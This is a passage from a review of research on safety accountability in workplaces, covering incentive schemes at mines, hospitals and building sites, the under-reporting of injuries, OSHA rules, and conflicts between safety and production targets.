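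The effect had not faded after a decade, even though the uranium mine's workforce grew from 197 in 1970 to 606 in 1979, so most of the later workers had never worked there without the stamps. The company raised the number of stamps each year to keep up with prices. Running the scheme took three or four hours of office work a month at each mine, and the union at the uranium mine asked to have it written into its contract. When the safety director there left the stamps out of eight pay envelopes as a test, one worker's spouse telephoned to demand them and another drove more than 50 miles to collect them.

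Workers may have hidden injuries to protect their own stamps and their workmates'. The penalty for hiding an injury was the loss of a month's stamps, but a worker who reported one lost at least that much. Fox and colleagues reply that a worker can't easily hide an injury that keeps him at home, and that state inspectors' investigations agreed with the company's records. Damage to equipment, such as a wrecked truck, is also hard to hide, and the reduction in damage accounted for 80–90% of the savings. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, although injuries at the uranium mine were already falling before the scheme began. Fox was also evaluating his own work, since he had designed the scheme as the mine's safety engineer.

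Fox and colleagues considered returning to the old conditions, without the stamps, but didn't want to withhold a useful treatment from people in danger. Their results support the claim that accountability can keep safe practice going for years, but don't show whether the miners would have worked just as carefully by then without it.

The largest set of multi-year results comes from *Long-term evaluation of a behavior-based method for improving safety performance* (Krause, Seymour and Sloat, 1999), which combined data from 73 programmes. On average, injuries fell by 26% in the first year and by 69% by the fifth. This suggests that safe habits strengthen with time, but Krause headed the consultancy that sold the method, and the 73 sites were its clients.

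Krause and colleagues followed sites for up to five years, and some of the growth in the average reduction over that time could also have come from less successful sites dropping out. Suppose ten sites start a programme, and injuries halve at five of them and don't change at the others. The average reduction is 25%. If the five unsuccessful sites drop out, the average rises to 50%, although no site has improved any further.

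*The Role of Management Commitment in Determining the Success* (Marsh, Davies and colleagues, 1998) reports that 11 of 26 British building sites withdrew from a safety study before it ended. The researchers had trained the contractors' own staff to measure safety, hold goal-setting meetings and post weekly charts. At the 15 sites that stayed, the average safety score rose from 82.5% to 86.5%, which means unsafe behaviour fell by a little under a quarter.

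Results depended heavily on managers' commitment. Safety improved significantly at all six sites where managers were most committed, at six of the ten in the middle and at none of the eight where commitment was lowest. This pattern is partly circular, because Marsh and colleagues counted sites that dropped out as failures, and managers who lose interest are likely to drop out. But it still shows that, in practice, such programmes end because managers stop coming to the meetings, rather than because someone decides that the crew has formed a habit and no longer needs checking.

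Workers on these sites paid little attention to the targets. In interviews, 96% knew about the programme, but only 9% could give the current goals and scores to within five percentage points. Safety improved anyway, so the workers were probably responding to their managers' interest rather than to the goals and scores on the chart.

### Payments that ended in health care

Health care offers clearer tests, because payers sometimes stop a payment on a known date while patients' records continue afterwards. Most of these payments rewarded quality of treatment rather than safety, so the tests provide evidence about how professionals respond to rewards but only indirect evidence about accidents.

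Hand washing is the closest example to a safety practice. *Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence* (Talbot and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme at an American teaching hospital that held whole departments accountable for their staff's hand washing and tied some money to the results. Observers recorded about 110,000 opportunities to wash. The programme began in July 2009, and from January 2011 onwards staff washed their hands at more than 85% of the observed opportunities. As at the mines, the accountability never stopped, so "sustained" in the title means that the improvement lasted while the programme continued.

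In *Effects of Individual Physician-Level and Practice-Level Financial Incentives on Hypertension Care*, Petersen and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 12 clinics for US military veterans into groups with different payments for treating high blood pressure and one group with no payments. Where individual doctors earned the payments, the share of patients who had their blood pressure under control or received a suitable response rose by about nine percentage points, compared with less than one point in the unpaid group. The improvement did not last through the 12 months after the payments ended.

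These doctors already knew how to treat high blood pressure and presumably cared about their patients. If professional commitment were enough to sustain a practice, we would expect it to have done so here. The payments may have been too brief to form a habit, or may have made the extra effort feel like paid work. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, but its random assignment makes it the strongest evidence that an improvement can end with the reward.

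A much larger withdrawal took place in 2014, when the British government stopped paying general practices for 12 measures of care but kept paying for others. Minchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, examined the records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Performance fell on all 12 measures within a year but changed little on six for which payments continued.

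The size of the fall depended on how the information got into the record. Recorded advice on diet and exercise for patients with high blood pressure fell by about 62 percentage points. Doctors have to enter this advice by hand, so they may have kept giving it without recording it. Some may also have ticked the box before 2014 without saying much to the patient. The records don't show whether doctors gave less advice, recorded less of what they gave, or stopped recording advice they had barely given.

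Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so a fall in them is harder to attribute to changes in recording. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by about 12 points, evidently because doctors ordered fewer, though some of the lost tests may have been unnecessary. If doctors had cut back on giving advice by the same amount, about 50 points of the 62-point fall in recorded advice would reflect changes in recording. This is only a rough guide, since giving advice and ordering blood tests are different work, but it shows how much a count of forms can overstate a change in practice.

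The same problem arises when a factory ends a safety target. If supervisors stop filling in inspection forms, the plant manager can't tell from the forms whether they have also stopped inspecting. Inspecting the equipment itself, as BP's auditors did at Texas City, serves the same purpose in industry as a laboratory result.

### Which meaning of "sustained" the evidence supports

The table orders the main results by the time of the last measurement, counted from the end of the feedback or reward, or from the start of the programme if it continued.

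| Programme | Last measurement | Was the accountability still running? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery feedback | Weeks | Observers present, but no feedback | None of the gain |
| Paper mill feedback | 4 weeks | Workmates observed, and feedback was due to resume | About nine-tenths of the gain |
| Pizza drivers' promises | 11 weeks | Not formally, but colleagues could still object | Belt use 68% and 200% above the start |
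| Hearing feedback | 5 months | Not formally | Use of ear protectors still rising |
| Earplug tokens | 6 months | No tokens | The whole gain |
| Munitions plant lottery | 10 months | No lottery | Half of the gain seen at 3 months |
| US blood-pressure payments | 12 months | No payments | The gain did not last |
| British general practice payments | 1 year | No payments | Thyroid tests down 12 points, recorded advice down 62 |
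| Hospital hand washing | Over 18 months | Yes | Above 85% |
| Consultancy's 73 client sites | Up to 5 years | Yes | Injuries 69% lower by year five |
| Mining stamps | 11 and 12 years | Yes | Days lost down by about 98% and 89% |

Safe practice can last for years while accountability continues. None of the long-running programmes had a proper comparison group, but the mines' results were large and held for more than a decade. The supervisors in Zohar's study also kept talking about safety for months, while their managers probably kept asking about it. A company that plans to continue its reviews can reasonably expect them to keep working.

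The stronger claim, that good practice continues by itself, has much less support. Some good practice does continue for some months, mainly when the safe act is easy or colleagues still expect it. No programme in the table was shown to keep its full gain for a year after the accountability ended. Supporters of felt responsibility are right that gains can last, as the ear protector example shows, but they can't yet say how to make them last reliably.

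Only the paper mill results suggest how strain might affect safety practice. Safety scores there fell during maintenance shutdowns and around the winter holidays, even though feedback continued, and then recovered. One shutdown brought in 500 extra contractors, so the drop may have come from newcomers who had never joined the programme rather than from regular crews abandoning safe habits.

A better study would start with crews that had worked under regular safety reviews for a year. Researchers would then randomly assign each crew to keep the reviews, lose the manager's review but keep feedback from workmates, or lose both. Comparing the last two groups would show whether workmates can take over from managers, which none of these studies has tested directly. Inspectors who didn't know which group each crew was in would make unannounced visits for at least another year, including during rush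 orders, and would record newcomers separately.

Such a study would need about 25 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference in safety scores, assuming a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between crews. The ethical objection that stopped Fox and colleagues is a bigger obstacle than the number of crews, but companies often end these programmes anyway, to save money or because a new manager has other plans. A company that already planned to end its programme could choose at random which crews stop first, and restart the reviews wherever inspectors found conditions getting dangerous.

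## Whether accountability makes people readier to report, speak up and stop work

Most companies learn about a minor injury only if somebody reports it. When one of the factory supervisor's crew cuts his hand, he can tell her, or he can bandage it and keep working. If he tells her, she can enter the injury in the plant's log or leave it out.

People who favour accountability think it makes silence costly. If the plant manager asks why a broken guard went unreported for three weeks, the supervisor will want to hear about the next one sooner. Critics think accountability more often makes bad news costly, since every injury she reports worsens her monthly figure. Both effects can occur in the same plant. As a rough model, a worker reports a problem when

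v + p × d > k

where v is the good they expect the report to do, p is the chance that someone will discover their silence, d is the trouble they would then be in, and k is the trouble that reporting brings. Accountability for hiding problems increases d, while accountability for having problems increases k.

Under the reward scheme at the two American mines, a miner could lose trading stamps for either hiding an injury or reporting one. Only reporting made the loss certain, so a miner who cared only about stamps would have kept quiet.

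### Finding the injuries that nobody reported

Researchers can't tell from a company's own figures how many injuries are missing, so they need a second source. They can compare the company's injury log with medical or insurance records, or ask workers confidentially which injuries they had and which they reported.

In *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, Pransky and colleagues (1999) confidentially surveyed 98 workers who did similar tasks at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but more than 85% had had symptoms they blamed on work. About 30% had lost working time or needed lighter duties because of their symptoms. Not every symptom warrants an official report, but workers who had lost time or needed lighter duties outnumbered those who had reported anything by at least six to one.

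Some workers kept quiet because they feared reprisals or didn't want to be moved from their usual job, which are drawbacks of reporting (k). Others expected little good from another report (v) because, they said, managers had done nothing about earlier ones. Some thought pain was a normal part of work or of getting older. Managers were pursuing a goal of no reported injuries and had made reporting harder. Pransky and colleagues concluded that safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting. That is plausible, but they had no similar sites without such incentives for comparison.

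In *Organizational injury rate underreporting*, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared injury logs with medical records for 38 contractors at one large building site in the north-western United States. A single insurance programme held the medical data for all the contractors. The researchers also surveyed 1,390 of the contractors' employees about safety climate. The contractors logged 3.11 injuries a year per 100 workers and left out another 10.90 that they should have logged, more than three-quarters of the total.

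Contractors with a good safety climate left out 47% of these injuries, and those with a poor climate left out 81%. At those rates, if two firms each had 10 injuries per 100 workers, the one with the good climate would record 5.3 and the other 1.9, so the firm that reported more of its injuries would look almost three times as dangerous. Lestari, Sunindijo and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, also criticise injury rates for putting organisations that report carefully at a disadvantage against those that report carelessly.

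Studies that compare safety climate with recorded injuries will tend to understate how much a good climate protects people, because firms with a good climate record a larger share of their injuries. Beus also warns that true injury rates may be far higher than official records show.

The contractors weren't randomly assigned a climate, however, and those with a good climate may have had better record-keepers. The medical data also can't show how many injured workers told no one. Workers whose treatment appears in the insurance records had already told someone, so much of the gap probably arose later, when the firm decided what to log. A plant manager who wants a full count therefore needs to check the people who keep the log as well as encourage the crew to report.

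Some evidence suggests that firm supervision encourages reporting. In a later survey of 1,238 employees in 33 organisations, Probst found that employees whose supervisors enforced safety rules left fewer accidents unreported. These employees may have thought it riskier to stay silent, or may have expected a report to lead to action. A survey can't separate these explanations, but the result counts against the idea that all pressure from above discourages people from reporting.

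### Prizes for having no injuries

Critics worry most about schemes that reward workers for having few or no reported injuries. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) is a review of the evidence by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency. It distinguishes these rate-based schemes from behaviour-based schemes, which reward acts such as reporting a near miss or suggesting an improvement.

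GAO found only six studies of how either kind of scheme affects safety. Only two of them examined reporting, and neither found an effect. This is weak evidence that prizes are harmless, because only one of the two covered rate-based schemes. That study relied on nurses' accounts of how often people at their workplace reported injuries, and nurses may not know about injuries that their colleagues hid.

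A third study found that rate-based schemes had no effect on the injury rate. This is some evidence against the critics, because the recorded rate should have fallen if prizes had stopped many workers from reporting injuries. It is also disappointing for employers, who presumably paid for the prizes to reduce injuries.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 researchers, officials, and employer and union representatives. Several thought that rate-based schemes could discourage reporting, especially when the prize is large and the injury is minor or easy to hide. They expected the pressure to be worse when a whole team loses its reward over one injury. The injured worker then has to consider his workmates' reaction as well as his own loss.

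The interviewees also said there is so little research because identifying workers who hid an injury requires medical records, which researchers seldom have. Probst and colleagues' study had unusual access to insurance data, but it compared safety climates rather than prize schemes. A study that combined medical records with random assignment to a prize scheme would settle much of the argument, but nobody seems to have done one.

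Prizes may not be the main problem. GAO estimated from a national survey that 22% of US manufacturers had rate-based schemes in 2010, while 69% disciplined workers for unsafe acts and 56% tested for drugs or alcohol after an incident. GAO found only one study on such testing, which suggested that it discourages workers from reporting minor injuries that are easy to hide. Discipline could have the same effect if managers learn about unsafe acts mainly from injury reports.

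Some of the pressure comes from customers. Among manufacturers that worked under contract, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of the others. Firm size may explain part of this difference, since larger firms are more likely to have such schemes. But if a firm could lose a contract over its injury rate, the firm and its managers have a reason to want a low figure.

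How managers treat safety in general seems to matter more than any single scheme. Three of the four studies GAO found on safety culture and the reporting of injuries or accidents concluded that a good culture increased reporting. At the Texas City refinery, where bonuses depended partly on injury rates, workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. A prize for reporting hazards would probably have achieved little there until managers dealt with that fear.

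### What US rules allow

US regulators have changed their position on rate-based schemes. In 2011 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, banned them at sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with very good safety systems from routine inspections. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of their participating sites were breaking the ban. The law firm Bracewell's briefing *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful* describes a wider warning in March 2012, when OSHA told its staff that rewards for few or no injuries might break the rules on record-keeping and retaliation.

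GAO asked OSHA to apply the ban consistently across its voluntary programmes. According to GAO, OSHA extended it to a programme for smaller employers in 2013 and added guidance on incentives to its inspectors' manual in 2015.

In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that forbids employers to retaliate against workers for reporting injuries. The rule's introduction treated incentive schemes as generally suspect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018). OSHA relaxed this position two years later, under a new administration. In a memo to regional officials, *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, Stille (2018) wrote that an employer may withhold a prize because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to make sure people feel free to report.

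Stille adds that telling workers they won't face retaliation may not be enough when they stand to lose a substantial reward. She suggests that the employer also reward people for identifying unsafe conditions, train everyone on their right to report, and find an accurate way to assess their willingness to do so. Rewards for reporting hazards or near misses are always allowed.

A critic in the trade magazine ISHN called the memo a return to blaming the worker and asked how an employer could make people feel free to report when reporting still means losing a prize. The suggested precautions only partly address this problem. Training and a promise of no retaliation may reduce k in the model, but k still includes the lost prize. The check on willingness to report is probably the best of the three precautions, because it could show an employer that the other two had failed.

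The rule was still in force in August 2026. According to eCFR's *Employee involvement*, part of a continuously updated but unofficial online copy of the regulations, employers must have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries, and a procedure isn't reasonable if it would "deter or discourage a reasonable employee" from reporting accurately. OSHA lists the 2018 memo as its interpretation of the ban on retaliation. The Voluntary Protection Programs have their own conditions for employers that want to join, set out in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect in June 2026.

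Enforcing any of this is difficult because, to prove under-reporting, OSHA's inspectors have to interview workers and compare the workers' medical records with the employer's log. They set out to do this at about 350 sites over two years from 2010, but the sites weren't a nationally representative sample, so the results can't show how common under-reporting is.

Many employers don't send OSHA their required yearly reports at all. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports an audit that found an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit them between 2016 and 2020. OSHA couldn't tell whether a given establishment had to report, which made it hard to remind or penalise those that didn't.

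### Speaking up about a hazard

A worker who reports an injury describes something that has already happened, but one who warns about a hazard has to persuade people that something might happen, and may imply that a manager has made a mistake. Researchers call such warnings safety voice, and expect more of it where people have psychological safety, the belief that they can speak openly without harming their career or standing.

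Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*, surveyed 249 employees at three Chinese companies, mainly in manufacturing and construction. Safety voice correlated at .52 with safety climate and at .44 with psychological safety. Accounting for psychological safety weakened the link between climate and voice by about a fifth. This fits the idea that a good climate encourages people to speak up partly by making them less afraid, but most of the link must have another explanation. Workers may also speak up because they expect a manager who cares about safety to act.

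Because the survey was cross-sectional, with all questions answered at one time, it can't show whether climate encourages people to speak or whether frequent warnings improve the climate, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The employees also rated their own behaviour, so liking the company could have raised all their ratings, as in the Australian mining surveys. More than half had no more than three years' work experience, so the results may not apply to more experienced crews.

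Neither this survey nor most of the research that Sun and colleagues cite measured accountability directly, but some of the earlier findings suggest when it might help. In one study, adult workers were less willing than younger ones to raise safety problems when they couldn't tell how committed their supervisor was to safety. Another found that workers with heavy job demands spoke up less about safety, while those with more control over their work spoke up more. A plant manager who asks the supervisor every month what her crew is worried about would make his commitment clearer. If he adds this to a crowded review and does nothing with the answers, he might only increase her workload.

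### Stopping the job

Stopping work is harder than raising a concern because everyone can see the lost time. Even if a company gives every worker stop-work authority and promises not to punish anyone who uses it, a worker who stops a job may still have to face workmates who wanted to finish and a supervisor who has lost an hour's output. Weber and colleagues (2018) describe this difficulty in the title of their study, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", which examines what helps and hinders workers in stopping work for safety.

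The supervisor's reaction is especially important because most justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. Suppose a machine makes an odd noise, and carrying on has a 5% chance of injuring someone. Stopping a crew of twenty for half an hour to check it loses 10 working hours. If the injury would keep a worker off for eight weeks, or 320 hours, carrying on loses an average of 16 hours (5% of 320). The stop is worthwhile even without counting the pain, but 19 times out of 20 nobody would have been injured if work had continued.

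A supervisor who thanks people only when the danger proves real would therefore thank them for one such stop in twenty and complain about the rest, and her crew would soon learn to keep working when they suspect danger. This is a strong case for process accountability, in which she asks what the worker knew when he stopped the machine and ignores how the check turned out. The plant manager needs to treat her the same way. If he counts the lost half-hour against her output, she has a reason to discourage the next stop, whatever the company's policy is.

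People also deal with danger without formally stopping work. A mechanic who thinks a repair looks unsafe may fetch a longer ladder, wait for a colleague or do another job first. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga and colleagues, 2021) raises this possibility in its title. If such adjustments are common, the number of official stops is a poor measure of how often workers act on their concerns. A crew with no stops all year may be afraid to stop, or it may be good at changing its methods before a stop is needed. A target for the number of stops would be even less useful, since people could meet it by stopping safe jobs.

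Lestari and colleagues surveyed 311 workers, supervisors and managers at three large building sites in Indonesia. Respondents said that project managers treated safety as a top priority and acted quickly to correct problems. But they said that managers' attention to safety was inconsistent and that they didn't express concern when people ignored procedures. Workers cared about safety but felt little personal accountability for reducing risks and little power to do so. Holding workers on such a site accountable for stopping dangerous jobs would be unfair unless managers first made it possible for them to do so.

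Even anonymous surveys may not show when people are holding back criticism. The Indonesian sites scored 4.45 out of 6 for safety climate, almost the same as the 4.50 earlier research found in Australian construction, although Indonesia's safety record is much worse. Lestari and colleagues suggest that the worst problems may lie with smaller contractors. Another possibility is that people were too polite or cautious to criticise their site, since researchers surveyed them face to face and nobody they approached refused.

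### When more reports are good news

Suppose the supervisor's plant makes reporting easier, and the injuries in its log double from 8 to 16 in a year. Either more people are getting hurt or more of them are reporting it, though with numbers this small, luck could also explain part of the rise. The log alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but records from the plant's clinic could be.

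| | First year | Second year, if people are more candid | Second year, if the work is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the plant's log | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Injuries treated at the clinic that should be in the log | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of treated injuries in the log | 40% | 80% | 40% |

If people are reporting injuries more openly, the clinic treats as many people as before and a larger share of them appear in the log. If the work has become more dangerous, the clinic treats more people and the share logged doesn't change. Both can happen together. For example, if 16 of 25 treated injuries were logged, the work would have become somewhat more dangerous and reporting considerably more honest.

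This check works only if injured workers go to the clinic. Someone determined to hide an injury may see their own doctor instead, so the plant should also ask workers anonymously whether they were hurt and whether they reported it. Nobody should receive a bonus for few clinic visits, or the count of visits will become as unreliable as the first measure.

Hazards need a different check, because they leave no medical record. The plant can send an inspector unannounced to count the hazards that nobody has reported. That number should fall as reports rise if crews are becoming more candid. If both rise, the plant is probably becoming more dangerous. The inspector shouldn't judge a crew by the share of existing hazards it has reported, because if the plant fixes reported hazards quickly, only unreported ones will be left.

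### What to hold people accountable for

Accountability for injury counts is the design most likely to make people keep quiet. Pransky and colleagues' case study and the views of GAO's interviewees suggest this, although GAO found no controlled evidence of how many injuries go unreported as a result. A company that keeps such a target should at least compare its injury log with medical records. Rewards for individuals or small teams carry the most risk, because a worker who honestly reports an injury can lose the whole prize for themselves or their friends.

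Rewarding people for reporting hazards gives them no reason to hide an injury. One study GAO reviewed found that behaviour-based schemes reduced injury rates, but another found no effect on reporting. Sun and colleagues recommend bonuses or promotions for people whose safety suggestions the company adopts, though they didn't test this. Paying only for adopted suggestions would discourage people from filing dozens of trivial ones. It could also discourage workers who have a concern but don't know the solution, so the company should thank people for reporting concerns too.

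The plant manager could instead hold supervisors and maintenance managers accountable for answering reports within, say, two weeks. This would address a complaint that Pransky and colleagues heard from workers, that managers had not acted on earlier reports, and it would put the burden on the people who control the repair budget. But no study described here has tested whether it makes anyone readier to report. It could also give supervisors a reason to discourage reports, because the deadline is easier to meet when there are few of them. The plant manager would need to ask the workers who made reports whether the answers solved anything, and use surprise inspections to find problems that workers had stopped reporting.

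## What happens when safety targets compete with production targets

Suppose the supervisor has until Friday to deal with a worn machine guard that one of her crew reported. Replacing the guard would stop the line for an afternoon, and a large order is due the same day. She can meet her safety target or her output target, but not both.

People who favour accountability think a manager will often meet her safety target even when it competes with production, because she will have to explain a missed repair just as she would a late order. Critics expect her to put production first, because stopping the line to repair a machine guard will certainly make the order late, while leaving the guard unrepaired will probably hurt nobody that week. Others think good management removes most of the conflict, since a plant that maintains its guards has fewer stoppages.

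At the dairy that Zohar and Luria studied, quality still took priority after managers set safety goals, and the bonus scheme at Texas City weighted cost far more heavily than safety. Neither case shows how often production targets override safety targets or how many people get hurt as a result. Researchers have studied this more widely using company accounts and injury records.

### Injuries at firms that only just meet their forecasts

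Stock-market analysts forecast listed companies' earnings each quarter, and investors can react badly when a company falls slightly short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent. A manager who is about to miss a forecast has a strong reason to cut spending or push employees to do more work before the quarter ends.

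Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at firms that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents with rates at firms that missed it or beat it by more. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, their data covered 868 US firms from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces. They excluded financial firms and regulated industries.

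Caskey and Ozel found a median injury rate of 4.24 per 100 workers at firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with 3.69 at other firms. After allowing for other differences between the firms, they estimated the gap at roughly 12%. At a company with 1,000 workers and the lower rate, a 12% increase would mean four or five more injuries a year.

The paper offers two explanations: firms cut spending on things like training and oversight, and employees work faster or longer. Injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where output per worker had risen. But a 10% rise in output per worker was associated with only about 1% more injuries at these firms relative to the others, so a faster pace, at least as measured here, can explain little of the 12% gap. The spending figures are indirect, because companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

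A firm that just missed its forecast was presumably under as much pressure as one that just met it. Comparing them therefore shows what tends to accompany meeting the forecast, rather than the effect of pressure alone. Some firms may have met theirs partly by neglecting safety, as critics would expect. A rush of orders could also raise both earnings and injuries, though it would not so easily explain why so many firms landed within two cents of their forecast.

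The gap was smaller where someone outside management had a stake in safety. Among the firms that met or just beat forecasts, injury rates were over 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence, and 4.8% lower in states where injury insurance cost more. Firms that relied on government contracts also had lower rates, and governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records.

This is some of the best evidence that accountability can protect safety when money is tight, but firms that stood to lose contracts or pay higher premiums may also have reported fewer of their injuries. The union result is less open to this objection, since workers can complain to their union if the firm doesn't report an injury.

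More attention from managers doesn't always improve safety. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet a forecast. This fits Zohar's argument that crews learn priorities from what their superiors ask about, since a visiting manager who is worried about the quarter's earnings will probably ask about output.

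Analysts' forecasts tempt managers to neglect safety, but the same analysts may make managers take it more seriously by asking about it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially firms with weak internal governance. In an earlier draft, Bradley, Mao and Zhang also found that these firms were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts.

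### Whether unsafe firms go out of business

*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014 and found that less safe organisations were more likely to survive. Most of the research team had expected roughly the opposite. If injuries cost companies enough to put unsafe firms out of business, safety and production targets would rarely conflict for long.

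Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, from Fisher College of Business. The researchers counted only claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or were likely to disable them permanently, since these are harder to hide than minor ones. An organisation that changed owners but kept operating counted as a survivor.

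The survival advantage associated with having claims was greatest for larger and older organisations. For those with more than 100 employees, it lasted until claims cost just over $9 million in a quarter, which almost none would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and high claims were more likely to harm young or fast-growing organisations. The financial reason to spend on safety therefore seemed weakest for the firms with the most money to spend on it.

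A firm that survives longer has more time to have an injury. For example, a firm with ten workers and a rate of one serious injury per 100 workers a year has about a 39% chance of at least one claim in five years and an 86% chance in twenty. Simply comparing firms with and without claims would therefore make injuries seem to improve survival even if they had no effect. The researchers measured claims by the quarter, which should help with this problem if they compared firms of the same age.

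The researchers also adjusted for industry, growth, staff turnover and output per worker, though sometimes only with rough proxies. Strong demand gives a firm more work in which people can get hurt and also makes it less likely to close, so demand may explain some of the link between injury claims and survival. The researchers couldn't tell from the data why firms with claims lasted longer. One of them, Anthony Veltri, suggests in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business Will Fail* that unsafe firms avoid costs and get more work done. INFORMS also suggests that firms may decide after an inspection that fines are tiny compared with the cost of a safe workplace.

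By contrast, Cohn and Wardlaw found in 2016 that firms' values fall when their injury rates rise, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Both results could be right, because a firm can lose value without closing and most firms in Oregon aren't listed on a stock market. But even if firms do lose value when injuries rise, that wouldn't help a plant manager who needs to ship an order this week.

Some companies seem to improve safety and output together. MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) describes how Paul O'Neill made safety his main concern as head of Alcoa, the aluminium producer, and set a goal of zero injuries at each of its 342 sites. Managers had to understand their manufacturing processes better to prevent injuries, and costs fell while quality and productivity rose. Six years later, earnings per share had grown by more than 600%. Alcoa's growth could have had many other causes, and magazines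 are more likely to report safety drives that succeed than ones that fail.

*Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* draws on research suggesting that safety and output support each other when a company manages them through one system, and conflict when it manages them separately. In the factory, this could mean replacing the guard on a day when the line would stop anyway. Pagell and colleagues' results suggest that few companies succeed at this. Joint planning also can't prevent every conflict, because some guards will break when an order is urgent.

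### When skipping a check pays

Many companies respond to the conflict by adding safety to the bonus formula. Whether this stops someone from skipping a safety task depends on how much they would gain by skipping it, how likely they are to get caught, and what they would then lose.

Suppose a supervisor can earn 30 extra bonus points for output by skipping a check, with a 25% chance that someone discovers the lapse. If safety is one item in her total score and a discovered lapse deducts 20 points, her expected loss is 5 points (25% of 20), so she gains 25 points on average by skipping the check.

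More inspections wouldn't solve this, because even if she were certain to be caught, she would gain 30 points and lose only 20. The company would have to raise the penalty or reduce the reward for output.

Now suppose that a discovered lapse cancels a separate safety bonus of 100 points. Her expected loss from skipping rises to 25 points, but she still comes out ahead because she gains 30. Skipping leaves her worse off only when the chance of discovery exceeds 30%. If the company also takes back the 30 points for output, she loses 130 when discovered, and the threshold falls to about 23%.

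| What happens if someone finds the lapse | Points lost | Expected cost when the chance is 25% | Chance above which skipping doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score falls | 20 | 5 | None |
| She loses the safety bonus | 100 | 25 | 30% |
| She loses the safety bonus and the output gain | 130 | 32.5 | About 23% |

Cancelling a bonus works less well against repeated lapses. If she skips ten checks in a year, she gains 300 points but can lose the 100-point bonus only once. The penalty also stops deterring her if she is caught in March, because she has no bonus left to lose until the next year. Taking back the output gains as well would remove the first problem but not the second.

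The bigger penalty also gives her more reason to hide a skipped check. Suppose filling in the form as though she had done the check cuts the chance of discovery from 25% to 5%. Under the first scheme, this lowers her expected penalty by 4 points, which may not be worth the trouble or the guilt. Under the second, the reduction is 20 points, which leaves an expected penalty of 5 points, the same as under the first scheme if she hid nothing.

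Other people may help her hide the lapse. If her crew or the plant manager would lose a bonus too, they have a reason not to look closely at the form. A company that adds a severe penalty therefore needs the work checked by someone who loses nothing by finding a lapse.

Supervisors don't always calculate like this, and many would do the check because they care about their crew. The example shows only what the bonus encourages them to do. If the bonus rewards skipping the check, the company is relying on supervisors to follow their conscience against their own financial interest.

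### What studies of safety bonuses have found

One laboratory experiment supports the concern about paying for output. In *Incentive schemes increase risky behavior in a safety-critical working task*, researchers trained 59 people to start up a simulated wastewater treatment plant. Over five hours, they had 48 opportunities to take risks by breaking the rules. Participants who received their pay up front or as a bonus broke significantly more rules than those on continuous pay. However, the simulation posed no risk of injury, and a five-hour experiment can't show how people would behave after years with the same colleagues.

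In *Why Bonuses Promote Deviant Behaviors*, Gagné, Jauvin and colleagues (2025) used self-determination theory to study why bonuses lead people to cut corners. One of their concerns is moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. For example, a supervisor might tell herself that everyone skips a safety check before a deadline.

Safety bonuses can also lead to under-reporting of incidents. SHP (2022), a British health and safety magazine, describes interviews with senior leaders from 27 companies in dangerous industries such as oil and gas, aviation and nuclear power. For 26 of the companies, the leaders described harmful effects of rewarding safety performance, particularly under-reporting. Yet 85% of the oil and gas companies in the sample linked bonuses to safety results. The interviews do not show how many incidents went unreported.

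The evidence from Sweden's nuclear plants is more reassuring. Sweden's radiation safety regulator asked for a study of whether the plants' bonuses might endanger safety. For that study, *Bonussystem och dess inverkan på säkerheten*, Torbiörn and Mattson (2009) interviewed five people at each of the three plants and found no sign that the bonuses harmed safe behaviour. If anything, including safety goals in the bonus seemed to help a little.

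The bonuses may have done no harm mainly because they hardly affected anyone. At the Forsmark plant, a couple of employees said they could earn as much by working an extra weekend. People there and at the Ringhals plant said the bonus made no difference to how hard they worked, and that they cared more about professional pride and the respect of colleagues. When one Ringhals manager made decisions that cost people their bonus, nobody complained, and the manager received praise for having the courage to do it.

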